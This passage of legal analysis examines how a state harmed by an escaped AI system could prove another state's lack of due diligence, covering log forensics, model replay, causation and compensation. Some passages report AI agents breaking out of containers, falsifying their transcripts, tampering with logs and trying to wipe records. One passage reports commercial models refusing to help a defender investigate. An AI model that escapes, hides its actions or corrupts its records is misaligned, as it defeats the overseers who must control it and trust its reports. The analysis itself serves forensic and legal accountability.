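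A moderate version is easier to defend. If V proves that a particular document exists, that only A can produce it and that it bears directly on a disputed fact, and A refuses to produce it or even to offer a confidential reading, the Court should be willing to infer that the document would have hurt A's case. V could argue for this but shouldn't count on it, because the Court could have drawn such an inference in both of its own cases and didn't.

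Suing in the European Court of Human Rights would probably not solve V's problem, even if A had joined the European Convention. The Court accepted jurisdiction over Russia's attacks on areas that Ukraine still held because Russia had strategically planned them to assume authority and control over people there. A regulator's failure to inspect a company is very different from such a planned attack.

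### Whether the logs are genuine

If A does produce the developer's logs, V has to know who held them at each stage and what each holder did with them. A record of this is called the chain of custody. The British navy took two of the Saranda mines to Malta for examination, and the United Kingdom filed a sworn statement from a ship's commanding officer to show that they came from the channel. During the hearings the Court refused to accept a photocopied extract from a document and insisted on seeing a complete original.

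Experts can compute a digital file's hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one character. If B's police record the hash of a disk in June and the Court's experts get the same code a year later, they can be confident that nobody changed the contents in between. A matching hash does not show that a log was accurate when the computer wrote it.

That is a serious limitation if the AI system could access its own records. Wijk and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts in July 2026. The agents broke out of their containers, the closed-off environments in which they ran, and replaced part of the software that carried out their commands. A transcript could then list a harmless command when a different one had run, and a hash of that transcript would not reveal the false entry.

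The agents also realised that they could edit or delete log files inside their containers, but correctly concluded that these were not the authoritative copies. Some tried to force a container to restart, which would have wiped the transcript of their recent activity, but the investigators saw no sign that they succeeded. V's experts should therefore check whether the system could have written to each log. A network operator's traffic records or a cloud company's bills are more reliable evidence, because the system probably had no access to them.

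Genuine logs can still mislead if one side chooses them. OpenAI first gave the outside investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added a set of 1,196, using a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators substantially revised their report as they received more data. V should insist on a search rule that its own experts can read and repeat.

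### Evidence that AI systems have analysed

No team of lawyers could read all of this. Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to AI agents and think their investigation would not have been feasible in the time available without them. Hugging Face also used AI to reconstruct the attack. Cameron recounts in *The five-day gap* that the commercial models the company tried first refused to help, because their safety features could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the attack data within the company.

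The AI agents that helped the outside investigators were often unreliable. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often missed the most important findings, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators thought a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. V's experts should therefore not use the model under investigation to investigate itself, and they should keep their instructions to the AI and all its output so that A's experts can repeat the work.

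They should also check a random sample of the AI's findings by hand. If 3% of the findings were wrong, a sample of 100 would have about a 5% chance of containing no mistakes (0.97^100). A clean sample of 100 is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 3%. Checking the findings doesn't reveal what the AI overlooked, so someone must also read some of the raw transcripts from beginning to end.

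### Replaying the model

If the developer has kept the weights, experts can run the model again in a copy of its original environment to test whether it can escape and roughly how often it does. They can't establish from this whether it escaped the same way during the incident. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. Experts can reproduce the random choices if the developer saved the settings, but tiny differences in how the hardware does arithmetic may still change a word, and one changed word can alter what the model does in the rest of a long run.

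A replay would also run under different conditions, because by the time of a trial somebody will have repaired the security flaws and cancelled the stolen passwords. In the July attack, the agents recruited one another and divided up the work, so a replay with a single agent would leave out much of what drove the attack.

A replay in which nothing goes wrong can be very misleading. Suppose that one run in 10,000 ends in an escape, and that the developer launched 20,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one escape was:

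1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 0.86

But if A's experts replay 100 runs, they have only about a 1% chance of seeing an escape. A could truthfully report 100 clean runs of a system that had been very likely to get out. (The number of runs is realistic, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments.)

Experts can also use the weights to test a disputed transcript by running the text through the model and calculating how likely the model was to generate each word. A passage an employee inserted afterwards might stand out as improbable, but a false statement generated by the model would not. Even an authentic transcript may not explain why the model acted as it did, because the UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models' visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable record.

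### Secret intelligence and trade secrets

V may have evidence that it does not want to reveal. For example, its spies might have recorded a call in which one of A's officials discussed the escape in May. The Court has no established procedure for evidence that only one side may see, so V would have to show A the recording, and A would learn how V had got it. If V instead offered a summary and asked the judges to trust it, V would be doing what the United Kingdom did with the naval orders. V would do better to use the recording as a lead and ask A for the minutes of the meeting that the official mentioned.

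A will probably withhold its own files on national security grounds and the developer's files as trade secrets. The trade secret claim is often sincere, because anyone who copied the weights would have the company's most valuable product. But experts can examine the weights on an isolated computer in the developer's building and take away only their results. The Court can also hold hearings in private. A would struggle to justify a blanket refusal if it had turned down both arrangements.

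### What an expert panel would need

Under Article 50, the Court could appoint a panel with specialists in computer forensics and AI, none of whom had worked for the developer or either government. State A would have to agree to let them in and to make the developer cooperate.

| What the panel needs | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The saved weights, with the software and settings from March | Comparing the model with the copies found in B and C; replaying it many times |
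| Raw logs, including failed runs and dismissed alerts | Reconstructing the escape without relying on the developer's selection |
| Independent copies from cloud companies, network operators and V | Detecting records that the system or the developer changed |
| Freedom to publish | Letting the Court and both states see how the panel reached its findings |

The panel would also have to question the people who ran the system. Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to understand how the company had compiled the data it gave them. The panel should ask, for example, who dismissed an alert and whether anyone outside the company heard about it.

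A and the developer are likely to object most to the panel's freedom to publish. OpenAI's right to redact the July investigators' report may have been a reasonable condition of a voluntary invitation. In a lawsuit, such a right would give the respondent's side control over the evidence against it. A should be able to request redactions, but the Court should decide on them after reading the full text. The panel should be free to say publicly whether any redaction affects its conclusions.

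## Proving that the state fell short of due diligence

Even if an expert panel established exactly how the system left the developer's servers in March, V would still have to prove that State A did something wrong. Penelope Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's current work on due diligence, notes in *Due Diligence in International Law* (2025) that it is a duty of conduct, not of result. Whether an accident occurred therefore doesn't establish whether the regulator was careful.

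The escape is still some evidence of neglect. Suppose that half of all states with AI developers supervise them well and half badly, and that in any year a developer loses control of a system 1% of the time under good supervision and 2% of the time under bad. If a developer does lose control, the probability that its state supervised it badly is:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01) ≈ 0.67

That is only a modest increase from 50%. If good supervision cut the risk to 0.1%, the same calculation would give about 95%, and V could rely almost entirely on the escape to prove its case. But nobody has measured how much supervision reduces the risk, so a court has no good reason to assume 0.1%.

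V therefore has to prove what A's officials did, specifically whether A knew or should have known of the risk, whether it could have acted, and whether the measures it took were reasonable.

### Calls for help in Tehran

The first two questions were easy to answer in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980). The attack on the American embassy in November 1979 lasted more than three hours. Embassy staff repeatedly telephoned the Iranian foreign ministry for help, and the head of the mission, who happened to be at the ministry, asked officials there in person. These appeals proved that the authorities knew an attack was under way and that they needed to act at once, but Iran sent no forces in time.

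The Court relied on Iran's conduct on other occasions to show that it could have protected the embassy. When armed men seized the same embassy in February 1979, the government quickly sent Revolutionary Guards, who freed the ambassador. Three days before the November attack, the police protected the building from a large crowd. Iran also stopped attacks on other embassies in the following months. The Court concluded that Iran had the means to protect the Americans and had completely failed to use them. Because Iran had taken no measures, the Court hardly had to consider whether its response was reasonable.

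V can use the same method. If A's regulator ordered another company to disconnect a dangerous system last November, and the company did so within a day, A would struggle to argue that it could not have done the same in April. V will have more difficulty proving that A knew of the danger. The embassy's staff could see the attackers and call for help, but V doesn't know that it needs help until its grid fails.

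### Knowing about the risk

A's knowledge that such systems can escape matters for its conduct before March, and its knowledge that this one had escaped matters for its conduct between March and June.

Published test results are good evidence of general risk. Coco and Dias point out that, under the no-harm principle, scientific developments that reveal a risk can be enough to trigger the duty, and a state has to keep up with them. A therefore can't defend itself by proving that none of its officials read the research. But A can learn little from results about other companies' models about which developer to inspect. It would be far more damaging to A's defence if its regulator had received a test report in January recording that this system had left its test environment in three of 200 runs. V should ask for the report's distribution list and the minutes of any meeting that discussed it,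 since these prove who read it and what they thought it meant.

The European Court of Human Rights relied on similar evidence in *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), which concerned a mudslide that hit the town of Tyrnauz in 2000. A state institute that monitored such hazards had written to ask for repairs to a damaged dam and for observation posts to warn the town. The authorities provided neither and had budgeted no money for them. The letters proved that officials knew of the danger, and the lack of funding helped to prove that they had ignored it. V's best witness may likewise be an agency inside A that asked for more inspectors and did not get them.

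### What a state should have known

If V can't prove that A's officials knew, it can try to prove constructive knowledge instead. Unlike the United Kingdom in *Corfu Channel*, V can then concede that A didn't know and argue that A would have known if it had taken reasonable care.

*The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace* (Kreuzer, 2024) finds broad support among states, including the Netherlands, for applying constructive knowledge to digital activity. New Zealand explicitly rejects this standard and would require actual knowledge, apparently because it fears that constructive knowledge would push states towards extensive monitoring. The United Nations experts of 2021 also thought that states could not be expected to monitor all digital activity on their territory, and Kreuzer adds that such monitoring would violate human rights.

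That objection is much weaker for A. Only a few companies in any country can train a system like this one, and a state can check how they isolate their tests without reading citizens' messages. Kreuzer argues that a state must at least use the information channels it already has and set up a basic system for learning of harmful activity. He considers a more demanding duty, such as requiring companies to report every serious incident, still best practice and not yet law.

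He also suggests circumstances from which a court might conclude that a state should have known of a cyber operation. They include unusually large data transfers, the use of government infrastructure, and routine investigative measures that should have detected the operation. The last is the most useful to V. If A's security agency monitors data leaving the developer's network, and its software normally flags transfers as large as this one, V can argue that the agency should have noticed the transfer.

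### From the developer's logs to A's officials

The developer's staff may notice only part of what its logs record, and A's officials may hear about even less. Within OpenAI itself, the leaders who handled the July outage did not hear about the agents' message board.

To establish that A had constructive knowledge of a log entry, V has to show that reasonable supervision would have brought the information to an official before June. That means proving that the developer's staff would have noticed the entry, that they would have reported it or an inspector would have found it, and that the official who received it would have understood it.

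No court has decided how far this reasoning can go. The table gives a forecast for five versions of what happened in March.

| What happened in March | Can V charge the knowledge to A? |
|---|---|
| The logs recorded the transfer, but nobody looked at them | Probably not, unless A had undertaken to check those logs |
| An engineer saw an alert and dismissed it | Probably not, unless A already knew that the company handled alerts badly |
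| Managers discovered the escape and hid it | Only if A had reason to distrust the company and did not check |
| The company wanted to report the escape, but A had no office that would take the report | Quite possibly, since even a basic system would have been enough |
| The company reported the escape, and no official opened the report | Yes, and a court might not even need constructive knowledge, since A had the information |

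The third version is the hardest for V, because A can argue that the developer deceived it, and a state cannot prevent every lie. V would have to answer by pointing to A's earlier dealings with the developer. If an inspector had caught the developer concealing an incident the year before, and A had kept accepting the developer's reports without question, A's ignorance in March would look like A's own fault.

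Even then, V must identify what A should have known. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), which ORF uses to explain constructive knowledge, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the police should have known of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person. V could not meet this narrow test for the period before April, because nobody could have said then which country's grid was in danger. V would have to argue that a test designed to protect one person from a criminal does not suit a hazard that could strike almost anywhere.

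### Whether A could have acted

In *Armed Activities* (2005), the International Court of Justice reached opposite results for two states that had both failed to control armed groups. Uganda had invaded the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1998 and occupied the district of Ituri, where one of its generals created a new province and appointed a governor. The Court held Uganda responsible for its own soldiers' abuses there and for any lack of vigilance in preventing abuses by others, including rebel groups acting on their own account. An occupying power has an express duty to maintain public order, and Uganda had the troops and the authority to do so.

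Uganda counterclaimed that Zaire, as the Congo was then called, had earlier tolerated rebels who attacked Uganda from the border region. The Court rejected this by fourteen votes to three. The region was mountainous and far from the capital, with almost no central government presence, and neither state had been able to stop the rebels. Uganda had proved that the rebels were there but not that Zaire could have done much about them, and the Court would not treat Zaire's inaction as toleration.

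Judge Tomka, one of the three dissenters, objected that neither difficult terrain nor the absence of government in a region relieves a state of its duty of vigilance. The objection is serious because the majority's approach might reward a state for leaving a dangerous area ungoverned. But Tomka's approach, taken to its limit, would hold a very weak state responsible for things it could not have changed.

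State A's position is much closer to Uganda's in Ituri than to Zaire's, though V has no equivalent of the law of occupation to cite. The developer probably works in a large city, where A's inspectors can easily reach it. A host state with few computer specialists could make Zaire's argument more convincingly. One government, in a position collected by CCDCOE, would not expect a state with limited technical capabilities to respond to an operation it had failed to detect, but would expect a response once the state was aware of it. If V gives B the addresses of the copies, B's lack of experts becomes a weaker excuse, because unplugging a server takes little expertise.

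To prove that A could have acted, V needs evidence of A's legal powers, staff and money. A statute that lets the regulator suspend a company's tests would prove that A had the legal power. Staff lists and budgets would show whether the regulator had anyone who could carry out a technical inspection, or could have hired someone to do it.

A may reply that its parliament never gave the regulator such powers. Britain tried a similar defence in the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872. Ten years earlier, during the American Civil War, a shipyard near Liverpool had built a warship for the Confederacy. The American minister in London sent the British government evidence of the ship's purpose, but it had sailed by the time officials ordered its detention. The arbitrators held that Britain had not used due diligence, because it had acted too late to be effective, and that it could not excuse itself by pleading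 "insufficiency of the legal means of action". They were applying rules the two governments had agreed for that dispute, but the principle still makes sense for A, which can change its own laws. Kreuzer similarly argues that even a poorer country without much technology can legislate.

### Whether A's measures were reasonable

Unless A did nothing, whether it fell short of due diligence will take up most of the trial. A will produce its laws and guidelines, and V should ask what officials did to apply and enforce them. The Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, adopted a resolution on protecting the environment beyond national borders. It requires both appropriate rules and an adequate level of vigilance in enforcing them against private and public operators. The International Court of Justice used much the same formula in its 2025 climate opinion.

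The inspection files are therefore likely to be the most important documents. V's experts would want to know how long each visit lasted, whether the inspectors tested that the developer had isolated its systems or only asked about it, and whether anyone returned to check that the developer had fixed the faults. A file that records the same unrepaired fault on three successive visits would be worse for A than having no file.

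According to Ridings, the Court also held in 2025 that the diligence required in a given situation should be determined objectively. This helps V because V does not have to prove that A's officials were lazy or acted in bad faith, and A cannot win by showing that they sincerely thought they had done enough. Ridings also notes that the Court did not explain what its "stringent" standard requires beyond an ordinary one.

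Spending is tempting evidence but often weak. If A spent $40 million on attracting AI companies and $1 million on supervising them, newspapers would print the comparison, but it would not tell a court whether another inspector would have found anything. It is more useful to compare the cost of a particular measure with the risk it would have reduced. Suppose that a full inspection in February would have cost $3 million and halved the risk of an escape that would do $10 billion of damage. If the risk was one in 1,000, the inspection would have prevented an expected loss of $5 million:

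0.5 × 0.001 × $10 billion = $5 million

A should have paid for it. If the risk was one in 10,000, the expected saving was only $500,000, and A could reasonably have spent the money on something else. American judges sometimes reason this way about negligence. International courts normally do not, although the Institut's resolution lists the probability and degree of the risk among the factors that set the standard.

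### Hindsight

The judges will make this calculation after the blackout, and people who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked volunteers about a city's precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who decided in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost of a further precaution. Most of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to take it. Telling volunteers to guard against hindsight made no significant difference.

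International judges have more experience than the volunteers and must publish their reasons. But a judge who has spent weeks hearing about hospitals without power might easily think that the risk in February was one in 100, and at that risk almost any precaution would have been worth taking.

The best protection against hindsight is to choose a date and ask what a reasonable official would have done with the information available then. The European Court of Human Rights did this in *Osman*. A teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and his father, killing the father, and afterwards the earlier signs looked ominous. The court went through the events in order and found no decisive stage at which the police knew, or should have known, that the family's lives were at real and immediate risk. It therefore held that there was no violation of the right to life.

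A court hearing V's claim could ask its experts to read A's files in the order officials received them, and to write down what they would have advised at each point before reading the next document. The court should also ask for the warnings that came to nothing. If A's regulator received 400 similar alerts between January and March and only one preceded an escape, V will naturally present that one. The other 399 would help the judges understand why an official might have set it aside, or show that A had ignored all 400. The judges also should not treat new safety rules that A adopts in August as an admission that its January rules were inadequate, because governments often tighten rules after an accident as a result of what they learned from it.

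Judging A by the standards of the time can also count against A, because those standards change. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that measures diligent enough at one time may not be later, as knowledge advances. If the escape had happened in March 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, A could have argued that nothing quite like it had happened before. An escape in March 2027 would come after Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government had all published accounts of agents breaking out of tests. A's regulator would need a good explanation if it had not reviewed its inspections between those dates.

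### Whether the duty covers digital activity at all

A can also argue that no general duty of due diligence binds states in cyberspace, so falling short of it would not be a breach. Neil McDonald doubted in 2019 that international law contains a free-standing duty of this kind. In his view, due diligence belongs to particular rules, so a claimant has to identify a rule that requires it. By contrast, the second edition of the Tallinn Manual (2017) concludes that a state must exercise due diligence not to let its territory be used for cyber operations that seriously harm other states' rights.

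Governments also disagree about due diligence in cyberspace. According to CCDCOE, the Czech Republic said in 2020 that states have a legal obligation to act, while Israel called due diligence useful in fields such as environmental law but doubted that state practice had produced a binding rule for cyberspace. Ireland's position on the Cyber Policy Portal is that the duty requires, at a minimum, all feasible measures to end operations that have serious consequences for other states. Digital Watch reported that, in the last stage of a five-year United Nations negotiation on cyber security that ended in July 2025, the European Union, Switzerland and Canada were among those disappointed with the draft text's treatment of due diligence.

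The dispute affects which months of evidence matter. Even the Tallinn experts did not think that states must take general preventive measures against future cyber operations, only that they must act against those under way or about to begin. On that view, A's poor inspections in January would not be a breach, and V would have to focus on what A knew and did after the escape in March. V would do better to present the case as one about a dangerous industry, like the Trail smelter, and rely on the no-harm principle, which requires precautions before anything goes wrong. This argument is attractive because the developer built the hazard in A with A's permission, whereas a hacker usually hides from the state whose networks he uses.

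The International Law Commission may eventually settle some of this. It added due diligence to its programme in May 2025, and Ridings delivered the first report in March 2026. The Commission's guide to the project, *Due diligence in international law*, says the report surveys material since the late nineteenth century and the questions still to be examined. According to UNIDIR, the report accepts that the legal character of due diligence is unclear and proposes to look for elements common to different areas of law, possibly including cyberspace. The report gives V a useful collection of authorities but no rule to apply.

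When the Commission debated the report in July, one of its members, Oyarzábal (2026), called for a more robust analysis of constructive knowledge, the "ought to have known" standard. His *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* also suggested that technological capability raises the threshold of what a state should know, and asked the Commission to take each state's abilities into account. If the Commission adopts both ideas, a court would expect more of a state with its own AI laboratories and testing institute than of a host state that only rents out data centres. But the project is at an early stage, so V should prove actual knowledge wherever it can. Even New Zealand accepts that a state which knows of the harm may have to act.

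## Causation when the wrong is a failure to prevent

Suppose V proves that A's regulator never inspected the developer, that the regulator had the power and staff to do so, and that a diligent state would have used them. A can still argue that the system would have escaped anyway. A would probably still be found in breach of its duty, but it may not have to pay for the blackout.

Lawyers divide causation into two parts. Factual causation means that the harm would not have happened without the wrong. Legal causation means that the link between the two is close enough to justify making the state pay. Nuno Marques, writing on International Law Blog, describes the legal part as a judgment about how direct, foreseeable and significant the connection is.

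A claim can pass the factual test for causation but fail the legal one. If the blackout closes a factory in V, and a supplier in another country then goes bankrupt, the supplier would still be in business but for A's neglect. Few courts would make A pay for that. A claim can also fail if the inspection would have prevented the harm only by coincidence. Suppose the system escaped through a fault in an outside network that lasted only a few days. A February inspection would have found nothing, but it would have delayed the developer's tests by a week, and by then the fault would have been gone. States don't inspect AI companies in order to delay them, so a court could reasonably refuse to treat the missing inspection as the legal cause of the escape.

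### What a careful state would have achieved

A court can test whether a state's wrongful act caused harm by imagining the same events without that act. If nobody had laid mines off Saranda, for example, no mine would have exploded there. When the wrong is a failure to act, the court must instead imagine an action the state never took, and it must first decide which one. A could have inspected the developer in February, ordered it to disable the system in March, or warned B, C and V in April, and each of these would have led to a different outcome.

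The fair comparison is with a state that did only what the law required. If due diligence required one inspection a year, V can't assume that A's inspectors would have visited every week. A will therefore describe the least it could lawfully have done, then argue that this would not have prevented the harm. V needs to establish the legal minimum before it argues that meeting it would have made a difference.

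The court must then work out how other people would have responded. This was easy in *Corfu Channel*, because a captain who hears that there are mines ahead will stop. It is harder for the February inspection, which would have prevented the harm only if the inspector had found the open route to the internet, the developer had closed it before March, and the system had found no other way out. A can point out that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents soon found another route after staff had closed one. V should answer that a careful regulator would have suspended the tests until somebody had checked the whole environment.

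V can plead several failures, and should lead with the one that requires the fewest assumptions about what would otherwise have happened. The best choice might be A's failure to warn V in April, since V's grid operators could have disconnected their control systems in response. But V would have to prove that they would have done so. If they ignored three serious security alerts the previous year, A will argue that they would have ignored its warning too.

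### Serbia's breach and Bosnia's missing compensation

The International Court of Justice faced this problem in *Bosnia v. Serbia* in 2007. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in July 1995, according to *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, 2007). Belgrade had close political, military and financial links with those forces. On 14 July the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, met Slobodan Milošević in Belgrade and pressed him to get aid agencies access to the prisoners and the local population. The American general Wesley Clark later testified that Milošević had told him he had warned the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, "not to do this". Milošević denied saying so. The Court found that Belgrade must have known of a serious risk of genocide and that it did nothing to prevent it.

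The Genocide Convention required Serbia to use all means reasonably available to it that might have contributed to preventing the genocide. Failing to do so was a breach, even if Serbia could prove that those means would not have been enough. The Court observed that this is generally hard to prove, and that several states acting together might succeed where one would fail.

The same question became decisive when the Court considered compensation. Bosnia had to show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between Serbia's failure and the injury. The Court would accept such a link only if it could conclude with sufficient certainty that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done its duty. Bosnia had not proved that Serbia's influence would have been enough, so the Court declared that Serbia had breached the Convention but awarded no money. Bosnia had also asked for symbolic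 compensation because Serbia had disobeyed the Court's 1993 interim orders, but the Court treated this as part of the same compensation question. If A ignores an interim order to help disable the copies, V shouldn't expect payment for the disobedience alone.

The Court was right to separate breach from causation, because a state can be careless without making any difference to events. But its test for causation was harsh. A government that does nothing leaves no evidence of what action would have achieved, and Bosnia had to prove how Mladić would have responded to pressure that Serbia never applied. The Court also considered whether Serbia could have averted the genocide as a whole, although the killings lasted several days and earlier pressure might have saved some of the victims.

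V can avoid that last difficulty by dividing its loss. Even if V cannot prove that A could have prevented the blackout, it may be able to prove that A could have disabled the copies four days after the grid failed. V should then claim separately for the remaining ten days, which would account for 71% of the total loss if each day cost about the same.

In its 2007 judgment, the Court said that it was defining only the duty to prevent in the Genocide Convention, so V can argue that a claim about a dangerous industry calls for a different test. However, the Court has since applied the phrase "sufficiently direct and certain" to an unlawful detention and expulsion and to environmental damage, so V can't expect to avoid that wording.

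### Uganda's burden in Ituri

Fifteen years later, Uganda relied on the Srebrenica ruling when the Court had to decide what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for the war of 1998 to 2003. Uganda argued that the Congo had to prove that armed groups would not have committed their abuses if Uganda had met its obligations as the occupying power. Uganda said that fighting in Ituri between two communities, the Hema and the Lendu, had begun more than a century before Uganda occupied the district.

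The International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022) rejected the comparison with the 2007 case because that case had not concerned an occupation. The Court had already found that Uganda, as the occupier of Ituri, had failed in its duty of vigilance, so Uganda owed reparation for a particular injury there unless it proved that its failure had not caused that injury. The Court added that the required causal link may vary with the rule the state has broken and with the nature and extent of the injury.

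Elsewhere in the Congo, the burden of proof stayed with the claimant. The Court had found in 2005 that the rebel groups there were not under Uganda's control and that Uganda had not breached any duty of vigilance over them, so it awarded nothing for damage these groups did on their own. Uganda had unlawfully supported one rebel movement, but the Court still had to decide, for each injury, whether that support was a sufficiently direct and certain cause. The Congo had argued that Uganda should pay for all damage that would not have happened without its wrongful acts, whatever third parties did in between. Uganda had replied that this causal link was not enough, and the Court kept its own test.

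The difference between the two areas matters most where evidence is missing. About 20 years had passed since the war, and nobody could say how many killings in a particular village a better occupier would have prevented. This kind of uncertainty counted against Uganda in Ituri, but against Bosnia in the 2007 case.

The Court also had too little evidence to calculate most of the damage precisely, so it awarded a global sum, or single amount, for each category of injury: $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. The Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* reports that the total was $325 million, about 3% of the more than $11 billion that the Congo had claimed. Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* records that Uganda was to pay it in five yearly instalments of $65 million,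 the last in September 2026.

V might want a global sum for losses that it can't count individually, such as spoiled medicines or cancelled operations. The Court did not require the Congo to name every victim or describe every building. But it said that a global sum may be suitable when the evidence leaves no doubt that the wrongful act caused an injury and only the scale of the injury is uncertain. V therefore can't rely on a global sum if it is unclear whether A's neglect caused any injury. V could also expect a smaller award, because the Court noted that tribunals which accept weaker proof in mass claims have reduced their awards to reflect the uncertainty.

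### Whether controlling a data centre resembles occupation

V would like A, B and C to bear the burden of proof that Uganda bore. A controls the territory where the developer works, and B controls the territory where the copies run. If B's police can enter the data centre at any time and V's can't, V can argue that B should have to prove that acting earlier would have made no difference.

The comparison with Uganda's occupation of Ituri probably fails. Territory is occupied when a hostile army has established its authority there. Uganda had displaced the Congolese government in Ituri, so no other government could keep order. B governs its own territory, as every state does, and has displaced no other government. *Corfu Channel* established that this kind of control does not by itself shift the burden of proof. If hosting a data centre were enough to shift it, almost every government would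 have to disprove causation whenever somebody misused a computer in its territory.

The victims are also in a different position, because people in Ituri lived under Ugandan authority, whereas V's citizens have their own government, which can protect their grid and collect evidence about its failure. B may also have less control over the data centre than it appears to, since a private company runs it and the company's customers may encrypt their data.

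The comparison is stronger if a government takes over the machines. Suppose B's security agency learns of the copies in May, seizes the data centre, sends the company's staff home and keeps the copies running to study them. Only the agency can then switch the copies off or record what they do. V could fairly argue that B should have to prove that the June blackout would have happened anyway.

Even then, V would be extending the Court's 2022 reasoning to a situation the Court did not consider. V's best support is the Court's statement that the required causal link may vary with the rule broken. V should combine this with the argument from the *Diallo* case that the party with the records should produce them, and should not compare a server room to occupied territory.

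### The European Court's real-prospect test

The European Court of Human Rights deals with the same uncertainty differently. *E. and Others v. United Kingdom* (2002) concerned four children in Scotland whose mother's partner had abused them. In 1977 a court had put him on probation for sexual offences, but social services failed to notice that he was still in close contact with the family. The British government argued that closer supervision would not necessarily have uncovered or prevented the abuse, and A will argue much the same about its inspectors.

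The European Court held that it was enough for the children to show that the authorities had failed to take reasonably available measures which could have had a "real prospect" of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm. They did not have to satisfy a but-for test. The Court found that better cooperation and monitoring might reasonably have been expected to avoid, or at least reduce, the risk or damage. The United Kingdom had therefore breached the ban on inhuman and degrading treatment.

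In April 2024 the court used the test in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*, a challenge to Swiss climate policy by an association of older women. Switzerland produces a small share of the world's emissions, and no Swiss law could have stopped the heatwaves that threatened the association's members. The court held that it did not need to determine with certainty that things would have turned out differently if the state had acted. It found that Switzerland had breached the right to respect for private and family life by leaving gaps in its climate legislation and failing to meet past targets.

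The test suits a regulator's omissions. If A could have sent inspectors with a decent chance of finding the open route, A can't escape responsibility by arguing that they might have missed it. The words "mitigating the harm" also cover measures that would only have shortened the blackout.

The European Court's test helps V less with compensation than with breach. The Court asks whether measures had "a real prospect of altering the outcome" to decide whether a state has breached the Convention. The International Court's test for breach in Bosnia's case, whether measures "might have contributed to preventing" the genocide, was about as generous. The European Court considers compensation separately, and normally looks for a causal link before it compensates financial loss. The Swiss association had not claimed damages and received only its legal costs. V could cite both cases to prove that A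 breached its duty, but would need a further argument to obtain compensation.

### When neglect probably caused the harm

The difference between a probable cause and a lost prospect is easier to see with numbers. Suppose experts estimate that the system had a 60% chance of causing a blackout like V's under A's actual supervision, and would have had a 20% chance under proper oversight. In 100 such cases, poor supervision leads to 60 blackouts and proper oversight to 20. Oversight would therefore have prevented 40 of the 60:

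(60 − 20) / 60 = 40 / 60 ≈ 67%

V's blackout has happened, so V is one of the 60. The probability that A's failure caused it is 67%, which is enough on the balance of probabilities. If oversight would have reduced the risk only to 40%, the answer changes:

(60 − 40) / 60 = 20 / 60 ≈ 33%

A's failure then probably did not cause the blackout. V still lost a real chance of avoiding it, since oversight would have prevented it in one case out of three.

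The probability of causation depends on the proportion by which oversight would have cut the risk. A fall from 6% to 2% also gives 67%. To pass 50%, V must show that oversight would have more than halved the risk. The Court has never expressed its "sufficient degree of certainty" as a percentage, but if it required 75%, V would have to show that oversight would have reduced a 60% risk to 15% or less.

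These results assume that proper oversight never causes a blackout that would not have happened under neglect. That may be untrue, since an inspector might insist on a hurried repair that gave the AI system a new way out. Suppose that oversight would have prevented 35 of the 60 blackouts but caused 15 in the 40 countries that otherwise avoided one. The total would still fall from 60 to 40, but the probability that neglect caused V's blackout would be 35 out of 60, or about 58%. The 33% is therefore a minimum, and V would benefit from proving that inspections sometimes backfire. A court would rightly want evidence before accepting such a strange argument.

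Experts could get some of the figures by rerunning the saved model, say 1,000 times with the route open and 1,000 times after a repair. They would then have to estimate whether an inspector would have found the route and whether the developer would have fixed it. The regulator's record with other companies is probably the best guide to both.

Evidence about what happened in this case should then override the averages. If the logs show that the system left through an opening on the inspectors' standard checklist, the probability that an inspection would have stopped it is well above 67%. If the system used a flaw that nobody had heard of, an inspection might have been useless, even if inspections generally work well. A can also argue that the more capable V's experts make the system sound, the easier it is to believe that it would have defeated a careful regulator too.

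### Compensation for a lost chance

A court could also award V damages for the chance it lost. If V's losses came to $6 billion, the two approaches would give these results.

| Risk under proper oversight | Probability that neglect caused the blackout | Award if V must prove causation on the balance of probabilities | Award for the lost chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | $6 billion | $4 billion |
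| 40% | 33% | Nothing | $2 billion |

Over many cases, the rule in the last column makes careless states pay for the damage their carelessness causes. In the first row, oversight would have prevented 40 blackouts in 100 cases, saving $240 billion. The 60 injured states would receive $4 billion each, the same total. The ordinary rule would cost the careless states $360 billion in the first row and nothing in the second, even though their neglect caused 20 blackouts there. Under that rule, a state would have no financial reason to fund a regulator that could reduce the risk by only a third.

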